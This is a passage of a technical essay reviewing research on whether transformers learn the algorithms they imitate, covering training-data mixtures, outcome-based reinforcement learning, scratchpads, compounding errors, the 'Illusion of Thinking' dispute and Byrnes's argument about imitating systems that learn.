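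In the training sequences, the number of random tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the first answer and the second trigger. If both numbers are three, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can therefore ignore the trigger and copy the token halfway along. This positional shortcut gives the right answer on every training sequence. Suppose a test sequence instead has one random token at the start and five in the middle. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3, so the shortcut copies a random token from position 5.

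Whether the model learns the shortcut depends on how the gaps vary. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all gaps).

If every training sequence has a gap of 3, R is 1. If the gaps 3 to 8 are equally common, their shares cancel, and R is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27.

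The ratio compares the strength of the two solutions early in training. Training on each gap strengthens a different positional link, such as from position 9 to position 5 for a gap of 3, or from position 11 to position 6 for a gap of 4. Because these links do not reinforce one another, the top of the fraction measures only the strongest one. The bottom measures the induction head, which looks for the trigger and is reinforced by every sequence, whatever its gap. The division by ℓ accounts for untrained attention, which spreads evenly over the sequence and so gives each position in a longer sequence a weaker signal.

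Kawata and colleagues proved that there is a threshold for R, up to a constant factor. Below it, the trained model copies correctly for every arrangement that fits in the maximum length, and above it the model fails on some of them. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because the induction head has to learn each trigger separately, while the same positional links work for all of them. In the weights of a model trained only on a gap of 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 dominated. After training on gaps from 3 to 8, the induction head dominated.

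Adding more gaps can be a very inefficient way to lower the ratio. If all gaps from 1 upwards are equally common, it takes every gap up to 12,367 to bring R down to 0.1. If the shortest gap is 10, gaps up to 26 are enough, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues worked out the mixture that needs the least computation, which makes each gap's frequency proportional to its size. With gaps from 1 to 10 in those proportions, all the values of q_ℓ/ℓ are equal and R is exactly 0.1, so these ten gaps can favour the shortcut less than thousands of equally common ones do.

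The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each of its two weight matrices. Each position's input also includes the previous token, which an ordinary transformer would need an extra layer to find. Three-layer transformers trained in the usual way showed the same trend, although the change from shortcut to induction head was more gradual.

### Rewarding only the final answer

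Many language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes out its own steps, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, no example shows the procedure. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model learns the procedure anyway.

Each of their prompts lists the links of two separate chains, in any order, and names a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it writes the last node of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 if that node is on the same chain as the starting node, and 0 if not. The model therefore gets the full reward whether it goes straight to the end of the right chain or moves back and forth along it first.

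A simplified calculation shows why easy examples matter. Suppose an untrained model takes the correct next step half the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it makes no jump with probability 0.25, so it earns the reward 62.5% of the time. From 11 steps away, it earns the reward 50.02% of the time. If training raises the chance of a correct step from 0.5 to 0.6, the success rate rises to 68% from two steps away, but only to 50.18% from 11 steps away. Rewards on the hard examples barely change when the model improves, so they provide almost no training signal.

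Ran-Milo and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer without softmax that starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. If a fixed share of the training prompts start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to walk straight along the chain from any starting point, in a training time that grows at most with the square of the chain length. If no prompt starts within a fixed fraction of the chain length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length. The first result also requires the training data to leave out examples of medium difficulty, but their experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

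In one experiment, the chains had 12 nodes and every training prompt started at most four steps from the end. The trained model solved every test case, including those that started 11 steps away, the farthest possible, and always took the direct route. A model trained on starts at all distances did slightly worse, solving 99.3% of cases and taking the direct route in 94.2%.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of equations with 15 variables. Every value is 0 or 1, so guessing is right about half the time. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of variables on the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. The reward again depended only on the final answer, apart from a requirement on the output format. They tested the model only on problems of the highest difficulty, 15.

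| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9% |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8% |
| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on the same kind of problem as the test left the model close to guessing. The second and third rows have the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems, so the gain comes from the easy problems and not from variety alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, scored 50.2% when trained on only the hardest problems and 99.3% when trained on the full mixture. Training on only very easy problems was not enough either.

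### Leaving out part of the rule

A bolder prediction of the view is that a network might work out an answer missing from its training labels if the remaining data determine it. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every time step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours were 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the answer for one of them. That pattern still occurred in the training rows, but Gray excluded the network's predictions for it from the training loss.

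Changing any one cell of a pattern reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite answer. Gray proved that a range of methods based on similarity, including nearest neighbours, must fail here. But the network had to predict four time steps in a row, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern at one step leads to wrong values at the next, in cells that training does check. Gray confirmed that two steps of data determine the missing answer but one step does not.

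Two-layer transformers sometimes recovered the rule from the seven visible patterns. With 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. All ten runs succeeded on a different rule, based on five cells, with eight of its 32 patterns hidden. Gray's explanation is that 24 visible patterns constrain the hidden ones much more tightly than seven do. The two rules also differ in other ways, but the five-cell rule itself became harder to learn as more of its patterns were hidden, and the success rate fell sharply once about half were hidden.

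The same experiment also gives evidence against the data view. In the successful runs with the five-cell rule, the network fed its predictions into the next step as probabilities. When Gray rounded them to 0 or 1 first, only one run in ten succeeded. The training data were the same and determined the missing answers in both cases, but rounding made it much harder to use the errors at later steps to correct the weights.

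Gray's second task used seven operators on six-bit numbers, including logical operations such as AND and XOR, and shifts that move the digits left or right. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d. One operator combined a and b, and a second combined the result with c to give d. The network had to identify the two operators and apply them with a new number in place of c. Gray trained it on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operators and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the accuracy for four withheld pairs, averaged over three seeds.

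| Withheld pair | Training includes intermediate steps | Training without intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| XOR and OR | 73.2% | 29.1% |
| AND and left shift | 55.3% | 14.5% |
| NAND and OR | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Right shift and XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% |

Nearest neighbours scored 0% on these pairs, and the best of Gray's comparison methods scored 18.2%, so the transformer did more than match similar cases. But it was far from mastering the rule, since a program that identified both operators would score 100%.

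The lowest score is for a pair that includes a right shift. This operator is lossy, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. A right shift by one place turns both 44 and 45 into 22, because it drops the last binary digit. XOR is not lossy in this sense, since its result and either input together determine the other input. Lossy operators make different rules harder to tell apart. For example, shifting 1 right by one place gives 0, and so does 1 XOR 1. If the second operator is XOR, both rules then return c, because 0 XOR c is c. A network that has seen XOR followed by XOR in training, but never a right shift followed by XOR, can choose the familiar pair and still match all the numbers it was given. Training does not correct this, because the withheld pair never appears there. Lossiness cannot explain the whole ranking, though, as AND is lossy too and its pair scored nearly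 twice as high.

### When a wider range starts to hurt

The obvious way to apply the data view is to train on as wide a range as possible. Naim and Asher (2025) tried this in *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, using 12-layer transformers that learn functions in context. The prompt gives several points on a straight line ax + b, and the model predicts the height of the line at a new x. During training, x, a and b all came from the same range. In the tests, x stayed between −1 and 1 while a and b varied. The table gives the average squared error.

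| Training range | Test coefficients within ±1 | Within ±5 | Within ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 27.85 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,217.84 | 2,472.45 | 2,092.81 |

Widening the training range from ±1 to ±10 cut the error from 27.85 to 0.49 for test coefficients within ±10, and from 4.0 to 0.26 for those within ±5. The error rose slightly, from 0.0 to 0.13, for those within ±1. Widening the range to ±100 made the model useless on all three groups. Its error in the last column was almost 50 times the error of about 44 that always answering zero would give.

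Naim and Asher attribute differences like these to the share of training points that fall in the test range. A tenth of the x values between −10 and 10 lie between −1 and 1, but only a hundredth of those between −100 and 100 do. When they changed this share while holding the number of such points roughly constant, the results changed with the share. The scale of the errors probably matters too. With a range of ±100, the square of a typical training answer is about 11 million. A squared error of 2,200 is only 0.02% of that, so it has little effect on a loss based on squared error.

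Even when widening the training range helped, it did not teach the models a general method. The ±10 model did well on coefficients up to 10 because these were inside its training range. Every model's predictions failed beyond an upper and a lower limit. Just past a limit, a model kept giving roughly the same value, and farther out its answers became erratic. Fitting a line by least squares has no such limits, and Naim and Asher conclude that none of the models had learned it or any other standard algorithm proposed to explain in-context learning.

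### What it takes to choose the right data

These studies do not support a single rule for choosing training data, and "use more varied data" would be poor advice in several of these cases. Ye and colleagues improved generalisation by removing the hardest examples, but only if examples at the limit remained. Ran-Milo and colleagues added easy examples. In the copying task, longer gaps helped more than a larger number of gaps. For straight lines, a wider range helped up to a point and then did great damage.

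Each remedy also requires knowledge of the target. To remove graphs with a diameter above nine, a designer has to measure the distances between nodes, and anyone who can do that can already tell which nodes are connected. To compute the max-sum ratio, a designer has to know which tokens are triggers and that the shortcut depends on the gap between them. This is a minor obstacle when the target is a known algorithm and the aim is to find out how networks learn. It is much more serious when the target is a brain or another system whose procedure nobody can write down, because then nobody can say which examples the network can handle.

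The results on equation problems are the best defense of the view that the training data decide. A designer needs only a rough ranking by difficulty to mix easy problems with hard ones, and the mixture worked even without the hardest third of the levels. The mixture does have to include easy enough problems, since difficulties 13 to 15 worked no better than 15 alone. The ranking also has to reflect the number of steps the procedure needs, which may differ from how difficult a problem looks to a person.

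Which training data are best also depends on the network. A graph with a diameter of nine helps a two-layer model learn the path-following algorithm but pushes a one-layer model towards counting links. The network's depth sets the limit that separates these cases, so on this task we need the architectural view as well as the data view to tell which examples are good.

Most of the evidence comes from small networks, and in each study the networks learned one task at a time. The main exceptions in size are the two language models that learned to solve equations, but at three billion parameters even they are small by current standards. A general language model learns many procedures from the same data, and none of these studies tested whether a mixture that suits one procedure might favour a shortcut for another.

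The examples also don't fully determine the result. Some of Gray's runs on the three-cell rule succeeded and others failed, even though the remaining data determined the missing answer. In the sorting experiment mentioned at the start, networks trained on identical data learned different procedures. Good data made the target's procedure more likely in all of these tasks but did not guarantee it.

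## The view that written steps or tools repair the imitation

Many of the networks described so far had to answer straight after reading the input. On a third view, this restriction causes most of the failures. A sorting routine would fail too if it had to stop after a fixed number of steps. A model that writes out intermediate steps only has to imitate one step of the target at a time, and each step is usually simple and works the same way for inputs of every length. A model that can run the target program does not have to imitate it.

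Tests on large language models support this view. Sinha and colleagues also used their running-total task to find the longest list of numbers that each model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. When four large models, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, had to answer directly, none could add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason in writing first, could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

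### How a scratchpad adds depth

A transformer with L layers can perform about L sequential steps before it writes a token. It then reads that token back in at the first layer, so the next token can build on a result that has already passed through all the layers. After T tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is about L × T. To compute the parity of a bit string, for example, the model can write the running parity after each bit. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit, so no forward pass has to combine more than two bits, however long the string is.

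The length of a scratchpad determines how much it extends what a transformer can compute. According to the theorems in *How Far Can Transformers Reason*, a transformer whose scratchpad grows only with the logarithm of the input length still cannot compute anything outside TC⁰. If the scratchpad can grow as a power of the input length, then for any function that an ordinary program computes in polynomial time, there are weights with which a transformer computes it too.

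In that paper, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues also asked when training finds such weights. In their cycle task, the input lists the links of a graph with 2n nodes and names two of the nodes. The graph is either one large cycle, with the named nodes on opposite sides, or two separate cycles of n nodes, with one named node in each. The model has to decide whether a path joins the named nodes. All nodes have the same number of links, so the link-counting shortcut from the previous section doesn't work. It takes n links to close a small cycle, so any n − 1 links look the same in both kinds of graph. The model therefore has to combine at least n links to get any clue to the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters that answered directly failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 training iterations.

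Letting a model write out its steps does not solve this problem by itself. Abbe and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, a standard transformer trained by gradient descent on a three-cycle version of the task gains no useful accuracy over guessing. They proved the same for a model that can write a scratchpad but is scored only on its final answer during training. This fits experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which a model rewarded for its final answer learned to walk along a chain only if some of the examples were easy. In the cycle task, all examples of a given size are equally hard.

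Training the model to write out the steps removes the obstacle. The model starts at one named node and follows the links, writing down each node, until it reaches the other named node or returns to the start. Each step requires finding only one link in the input, and transformers learned the task easily in this form.

### How much each step can see

A model can learn these steps and still fail on a longer walk. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on 24-node graphs where the walk took six steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size where the walk took 12. The model soon solved the six-step walks perfectly but failed on the 12-step ones. Every training walk ended after six steps, and the model had access to all its earlier output, so it could learn to stop by counting its steps.

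The version that generalised shows the model only the question and the current state. A special token separates the states, and a mask hides the earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues also renumber the positions so that the current state always appears to directly follow the question. They call this an inductive scratchpad, because the model only has to learn the rule that leads from one state to the next. On parity, a model trained on up to 30 bits was accurate on up to 50 or 55, depending on the seed. On addition, one format extended from 10 digits to 18, and another, which writes the input less naturally, extended from 4 digits to 26. These gains are substantial, but the target algorithms work at any length.

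*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result for sorting. The team trained a transformer to carry out selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and appends it to a new list. The training lists had at most eight numbers. Although the network received the partly sorted list at every stage, its accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. On long lists, its attention spread over many positions, and it often wrote the same number repeatedly. Writing the numbers in binary, along with other small changes, improved accuracy on short lists but did not fix the failure on long ones.

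Yan and colleagues then added a component that learns to hide each number once the network has written it. With this mask, the network sorted lists of 100 numbers without error. They also reused the network to find minimums within Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. After training on graphs with at most eight nodes, the system was almost perfectly accurate on graphs with up to 100. But Yan and colleagues wrote the outer program that controls when each component runs, so the networks imitated only the subroutines.

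### Separate contexts for subproblems

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to problems that contain smaller problems. When their recursive model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new context containing only that subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, it doubles 2 to get 4 in one context, squares 4 to get 6 in another, and adds 1 to get 7. Yang and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one trained on the same computations, each written out as a single sequence. Both were six-layer transformers, and the training sequences had up to 595 tokens.

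| Length of the computation, relative to the training limit | Everything in one context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The ordinary model ended up close to guessing among the ten possible last digits. Yang and colleagues proved that an ordinary transformer can simulate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the ordinary model's failure.

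Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a full context contains more material for shortcuts. They tested this by planting a shortcut in the training data, where the result of a deeply nested step always equalled the final answer. A model with this result in its context could copy it. When the two values no longer matched, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which did not have that value in its context when it wrote the final answer, scored 87.3%. In six such tests, the ordinary model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

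Yang and colleagues also proved that a model with this kind of shortcut can solve a subproblem inside a familiar sequence but get it wrong when it appears alone. A recursive model that fits its training data cannot fail this way, because its input never includes the surrounding sequence. This guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. On the longest computations, some individual contexts were longer than any in training, and accuracy dropped. The experiments show that models can learn shortcuts from written steps, but they don't measure how often large language models rely on such shortcuts.

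### How errors compound

A model that has learned the right step can still fail on a long task, because every step is another chance to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently and without repairing mistakes, it completes n steps with probability p^n. This probability falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same probability. For example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the length at which the model has an even chance of success from about 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that gains that look small on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

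The formula underestimates the accuracy of a model that checks its work. A model with 99% accuracy per step that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy. If one mistake makes later ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in models that answered without written reasoning, the formula overestimates accuracy. Deleting the earlier turns from the context reduced this effect, while asking the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

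The formula also overestimates the chance of success if a few steps are much harder than the rest. Suppose a model always gets 194 of a task's 195 steps right but succeeds on the last one only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is about 99.5%, which gives a predicted success rate of about 41%, but the true rate is 10%. For any given average, success is most likely when all steps are equally hard.

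Liao (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* that exponential decay is unavoidable on any long, unbroken chain of reasoning. The argument assumes that random disturbances at each step shrink the difference between a model's state on a correct path and its state on an incorrect one by at least a fixed factor. Exponential decay follows immediately from this assumption, which Liao does not derive. The theorem also excludes backtracking and outside feedback, so it has little bearing on models that reread and correct what they have written.

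Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a related bound in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a learner copies a teacher's decisions. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε on the states that the teacher visits, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most εT². The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can lead the imitator into states that the teacher never visited, where it has no training examples and may keep failing until the end. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the imitator makes one mistake on average if it recovers immediately, and about 37 if it never recovers.

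Ross and Bagnell later worked with Geoffrey Gordon on a remedy that collects the teacher's decisions in the states the imitator reaches. This is easy when the teacher is an algorithm that can run from any state, but harder when it is a person or an animal, whose behaviour a researcher can only record.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument against the view is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that become longer as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero beyond a size that differed between models. Near that point,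 the models began to write less reasoning, though most were well below their output limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Compounding errors alone could produce such a collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The table gives the chance of a flawless solution if the accuracy per move is constant.

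| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 35.9% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 1.7% | 66.4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would solve most puzzles with five disks and almost none with ten, although it follows the same procedure in both. Sinha and colleagues interpret the results this way, noting that the models start out correctly, so they seem to have the right plan but fail to carry it out. This would also explain why giving the models the algorithm made no difference.

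A constant error rate does not explain all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle were rare in the models' training data. If so, familiarity still matters when a model writes out its steps, as the data view predicts.

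*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a reply by Alex Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the tests confused reasoning ability with output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The first objection has merit for the largest towers. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, while Shojaee and colleagues allowed at most 64,000. But output limits cannot explain failures with eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,550 tokens.

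The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct for River Crossing with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats for all groups of more than three pairs. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A trip from one such position to another can move just one pair. With six pairs, the first trip that splits up the agents leaves at least three behind, and the return trip brings at least one back. The starting bank then has at least four agents, too many for the boat to take at once. The next trip can therefore move only one pair, and the return trip must bring a pair back. Marking a model wrong on such a puzzle doesn't measure its reasoning. The 11-move puzzle has a solution, so the objection doesn't explain the failure on it.

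### One move per call

If execution is the problem, breaking a task into single steps should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system completed the puzzle without error. It used separate model calls for each move, chose among several answers by vote, and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble.

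Simple arithmetic shows how voting makes this possible. Without votes, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing. Suppose that each call is right 99.9% of the time, the calls err independently, and the first answer to receive three votes wins. Even if all the wrong votes agree, a wrong move then wins only about once in 100 million decisions, and the model solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped, but their models voted on the total of a whole list. A vote on a total is correct only if the model gets every step right, so correct votes become rare as the list grows.

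Voting fails when the calls make the same mistake. If a model gets a move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right move wins a first-to-three vote 32% of the time. *LEAD* reports such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks, which helps explain why voting works well there.

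In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made most of its errors after choosing the right move. When it wrote out the new board, it tended to drop a checker from a long row of the same colour, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in small transformers, which failed to copy long strings with repeated symbols. Writing out steps therefore does not remove the limits of a forward pass, because the model still has to produce each step correctly.

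The remedy in *LEAD* gives the model more context at difficult points. If the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then counts how often each option for the current move appears in the rest. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 13, whereas single-move calls had failed beyond n = 11. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with n = 17, a puzzle of 323 moves. At n = 13, o4-mini used about seven million tokens per solution, or roughly 36,000 per move.

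These results complicate the case for hiding earlier work. A short context keeps shortcuts and old errors from affecting a step, but it also leaves out information the model could use to correct a new error. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could make several moves per call instead of only one. It ran at low reasoning effort and is the newest model in these studies, so current models probably have higher limits.

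### Calling the original program

A model can avoid most of these steps by running a program. According to *LEAD*, the *Comment* reports that the models that failed to list a puzzle's moves could write a Python function that generates the whole solution. The model only has to recognise the puzzle, write the function, enter the right number of disks and report the result. If it gets each of the four steps right 99% of the time, it succeeds about 96% of the time, however many disks there are.

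When a network calls a program to run the algorithm, it no longer imitates the algorithm. The program computes the answers, so their exactness is no evidence that the network has learned the algorithm. The network still has to learn from examples when to call the program and what to enter. If every multiplication worth handing to a calculator in training had numbers of at least four digits, a model could learn to call the calculator only when it sees a long number, and answer directly when asked for the product of twenty short ones. Sinha and colleagues add that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution, and that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program.

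An average score can also hide mistakes in deciding when to call a tool. If a model uses a flawless tool on 90% of problems and is right on 60% of the others, it scores 96% overall, but all its errors are on problems where it did not call the tool.

Tools help only if someone has the original program or can write an equivalent one, and nobody has or can write such a program for a brain. Written steps, like the choice of training data, often require knowledge of the target. Abbe and colleagues knew how to search a graph, and Yang and colleagues knew where each subproblem began and ended. The models that Ran-Milo and colleagues trained found useful steps from rewards alone, but the researchers still needed correct final answers and a supply of easy problems.

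## The view that a fixed network cannot imitate a system that learns

The targets described so far follow a fixed procedure, but brains and many artificial systems change as they learn. An imitator's weights usually stop changing once its training ends. According to a fourth view, the imitator can therefore reproduce what the target had learned by the end of the recorded period, but it cannot go on learning as the target would.

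Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view in 2026 using the example of a deep Q-network, a system that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning. For each possible move, the network estimates the total reward that will follow, counting later rewards for less. It mostly plays the move with the highest estimate. It then adjusts its weights to bring the estimate for the move it played closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next move. If the reward is 1, the best next move has an estimate of 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate moves toward 10.9. Each update relies on estimates that earlier updates produced, so the network's skill builds up over a long series of them.

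Suppose a transformer learns to predict a Q-network's moves as the Q-network learns to play the game Breakout, starting from random weights and continuing for a million updates. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays on its own. Byrnes predicts that over the next ten million moves it will not keep improving to a level far above the Q-network's best recorded play. To do that, it would have to reproduce in its activations (the temporary values it computes from its input) what the Q-network does by changing its weights.

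Byrnes accepts that imitation is possible in principle, since an ideal learner that considered every computable program would eventually settle on the Q-network itself, including its update rule. But training a transformer only finds the forward pass that comes closest to the Q-network's behaviour, and Byrnes doubts that any forward pass comes close to a million updates of a different network. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of updates is to run it.

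Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few updates. He also thinks a language model can imitate a person who has just spent a month studying category theory, but not the years-long process of building a new field. His argument does not cover systems in which ordinary code keeps updating the weights. He does not conclude that language models are weak or cannot become superintelligent.

An imitator only has to match the target's behaviour, so it need not keep track of the target's weights. Updating a million weights a million times takes a trillion changes, but a way of learning that needs less computation might lead to similar improvement. The argument therefore depends on whether such a method would fit in a frozen transformer and whether training would find it. Byrnes points out that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of choices,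 far less than the information in the code of such an algorithm. But imitation training is a different kind of search, because every recorded move provides a correction.

### A textbook in the context window

Byrnes often illustrates the argument with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, or develop the subject further. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

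His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who does not understand matrix multiplication. A student would study for weeks, and the changes in her brain would let her understand later sentences. The model has to make sense of the books from scratch in every forward pass, with the same weights each time. Written notes do not help, in his view, because they are more text that the model cannot understand. If the student could send her finished notes back in time to herself before she had studied the subject, she would still need weeks to learn it.

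Byrnes also cites indirect evidence, such as the large sums that companies spend on training data and the trouble language models have with unusual private codebases. These observations fit his explanation, but they would also fit the view that models can learn new concepts from context, but only slowly or unreliably.

One commenter on the argument replied that a model's stored activations can substitute for updated weights. As a transformer processes text, each layer stores values that it can use at later positions. If the model writes a good explanation of a new concept, such as a matrix, the values stored at the end of the explanation could represent that concept, and the model could reuse them later.

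Byrnes objected that this information cannot travel from later layers back to earlier ones. At a new position, layer 10 can use only values that have passed through nine layers, so it cannot use a concept that took 30 layers to work out. The commenter agreed but pointed out that tokens the model writes re-enter at the first layer, which is how a scratchpad adds serial depth.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each new concept builds on the previous one and takes 15 layers to work out. The model can reach the second concept in a single pass but not the third. If it can write explanations that each take five layers to process, it can reach the sixth, because five explanations and one new concept take 5 × 5 + 15 = 40 layers. There would be no such limit if an explanation made a concept usable without going back through the earlier ones.

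Byrnes believes no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. A commenter thought such a text might exist for a near-future model, since reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. The commenter also argued that automating AI research may not require learning this deep, because models have already learned the relevant fields in training.

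The theorem on long scratchpads from the previous section implies that a transformer can simulate a learning algorithm if it can write enough steps. Byrnes accepts this but considers such a simulation as unrealistic as a person carrying out a program by hand without understanding it.

### Whether the limit comes from depth

Another commenter argued that Byrnes had identified a limit of transformers, not of imitation. Gradient descent is sequential, since each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The number of these steps that a transformer can carry out in one forward pass is therefore at most proportional to its number of layers, however long its context. This would be true whether the transformer learned by imitation or by reinforcement learning, or someone set its weights by hand.

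*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) describes a learner by a state, a rule that updates the state after each observation, and a rule that chooses the next action. Under some conditions on these rules, the paper proves by construction that for any fixed number of steps H, a frozen transformer with depth at most proportional to H can imitate the learner as closely as desired. The proof doesn't show that a shallower network would fail.

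The bound on lost reward also grows with the number of steps, H. If the imitator's action probabilities differ from the learner's by at most ε at every step, and the total reward lies between 0 and B, the expected reward differs by at most B × H × ε. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000 steps. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that anyway.

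A recurrent network would avoid the depth limit. Standard reinforcement learning repeatedly applies the same update rule, so a recurrent imitator might learn that rule from short records and keep applying it. Byrnes agrees that a state with a billion numbers could in principle stand in for a billion weights. But he strongly believes that training would not find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original algorithm. He does not argue for this in detail, and it is the part of his case that experiments can most easily test.

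### Training on records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) claimed in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* to have trained an imitator that keeps learning. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded all its observations, actions and rewards. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record before it. Because the algorithm's actions improve over the course of each record, they reasoned that the transformer could predict them accurately only by learning how the algorithm improves.

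Dark Room, one of the test environments, is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The agent knows its own position and receives a reward when it reaches the goal, which stays in the same place across 20-step episodes. After training on records from other goals, the transformer improved over successive episodes with its weights frozen. A transformer trained only on expert play failed in most of the environments. The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal method.

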